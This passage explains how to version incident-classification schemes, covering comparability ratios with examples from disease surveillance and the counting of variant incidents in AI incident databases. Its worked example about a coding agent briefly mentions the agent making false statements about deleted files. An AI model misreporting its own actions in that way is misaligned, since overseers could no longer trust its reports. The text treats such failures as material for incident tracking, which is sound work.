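Versioning the scheme makes the remaining changes manageable. Each label is stored with the version that produced it, and a new label is added beside the old one instead of replacing it. Editors could publish a new version once a year and use provisional labels in between. AIDS, for example, was first defined for national reporting in September 1982, and minor revisions followed, according to the CDC's *Revision of the Case Definition of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome for National Reporting*. MMWR's *1987 Revision of Case Definition for AIDS for Surveillance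 Purposes* (1987) made a larger revision and recommended applying the new definition to patients whom doctors had already reported.

#### Coding a sample under both versions

Recoding every old record may cost too much, and some records will lack the necessary details. Statisticians who count causes of death therefore code a sample under both versions and calculate a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = cases in the category under the new version ÷ cases in the category under the old version

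When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, its National Center for Health Statistics recoded a large sample of deaths from 1996. It attributed about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules than under the old ones. Without this comparison, the drop would have looked like sudden medical progress.

Suppose the coding agent's developer classifies 500 recent incidents under both versions of its scheme. The old version puts 300 of them under ordinary error, and the new one puts 270 there because the other 30 go to "interference between copies". The comparability ratio is 270/300, or 0.90. If the developer counted 1,000 ordinary errors last year under the old version and 945 this year under the new one, ordinary errors appear to have fallen by 5.5%. But last year's total would have been about 900 under the new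 version, so they rose by about 5%. With a sample of this size, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.93, which puts the rise between about 1% and 9%.

The ratio holds only for periods with a similar mix of cases. If customers began running several copies of the agent last year, there was hardly any interference before then, so multiplying earlier totals by 0.90 would wrongly remove ordinary errors. The developer should sample each period it wants to compare.

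#### Variants of a known incident

Creating a new category also means deciding how to count repeated reports. Once the developer understands how one copy of the agent interferes with another, it may receive hundreds of reports of the same failure. Writing a full record for each would take time that editors need for unfamiliar cases.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that the AI Incident Database classify an incident as a "variant" if it has the same causative factors as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. In their example, a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies people, and each misidentification after the first is a variant of it. Each variant would have an identifier made up of the database's name, the incident number and the variant number, so that people could still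 cite a particular event. When they announced the change, they added that collections of variants could supply test cases for future systems.

The definition requires a variant to have the same causes as the original, but editors seldom know the causes when a report arrives. If they file every false statement about deleted files as a variant of the first, cases caused by out-of-date listings will be lost among those caused by interference. "Possible variant" would be a safer entry until someone has seen the logs.

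Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The answer depends on the purpose. Calculating the PRR requires a count of every separate event, while the Good-Turing estimate requires knowing which kinds have occurred only once. If a database kept only the first case, a fault with 5,000 victims would look as rare as a fault with one. Databases should therefore store the number of variants, even when nobody has time to describe them.
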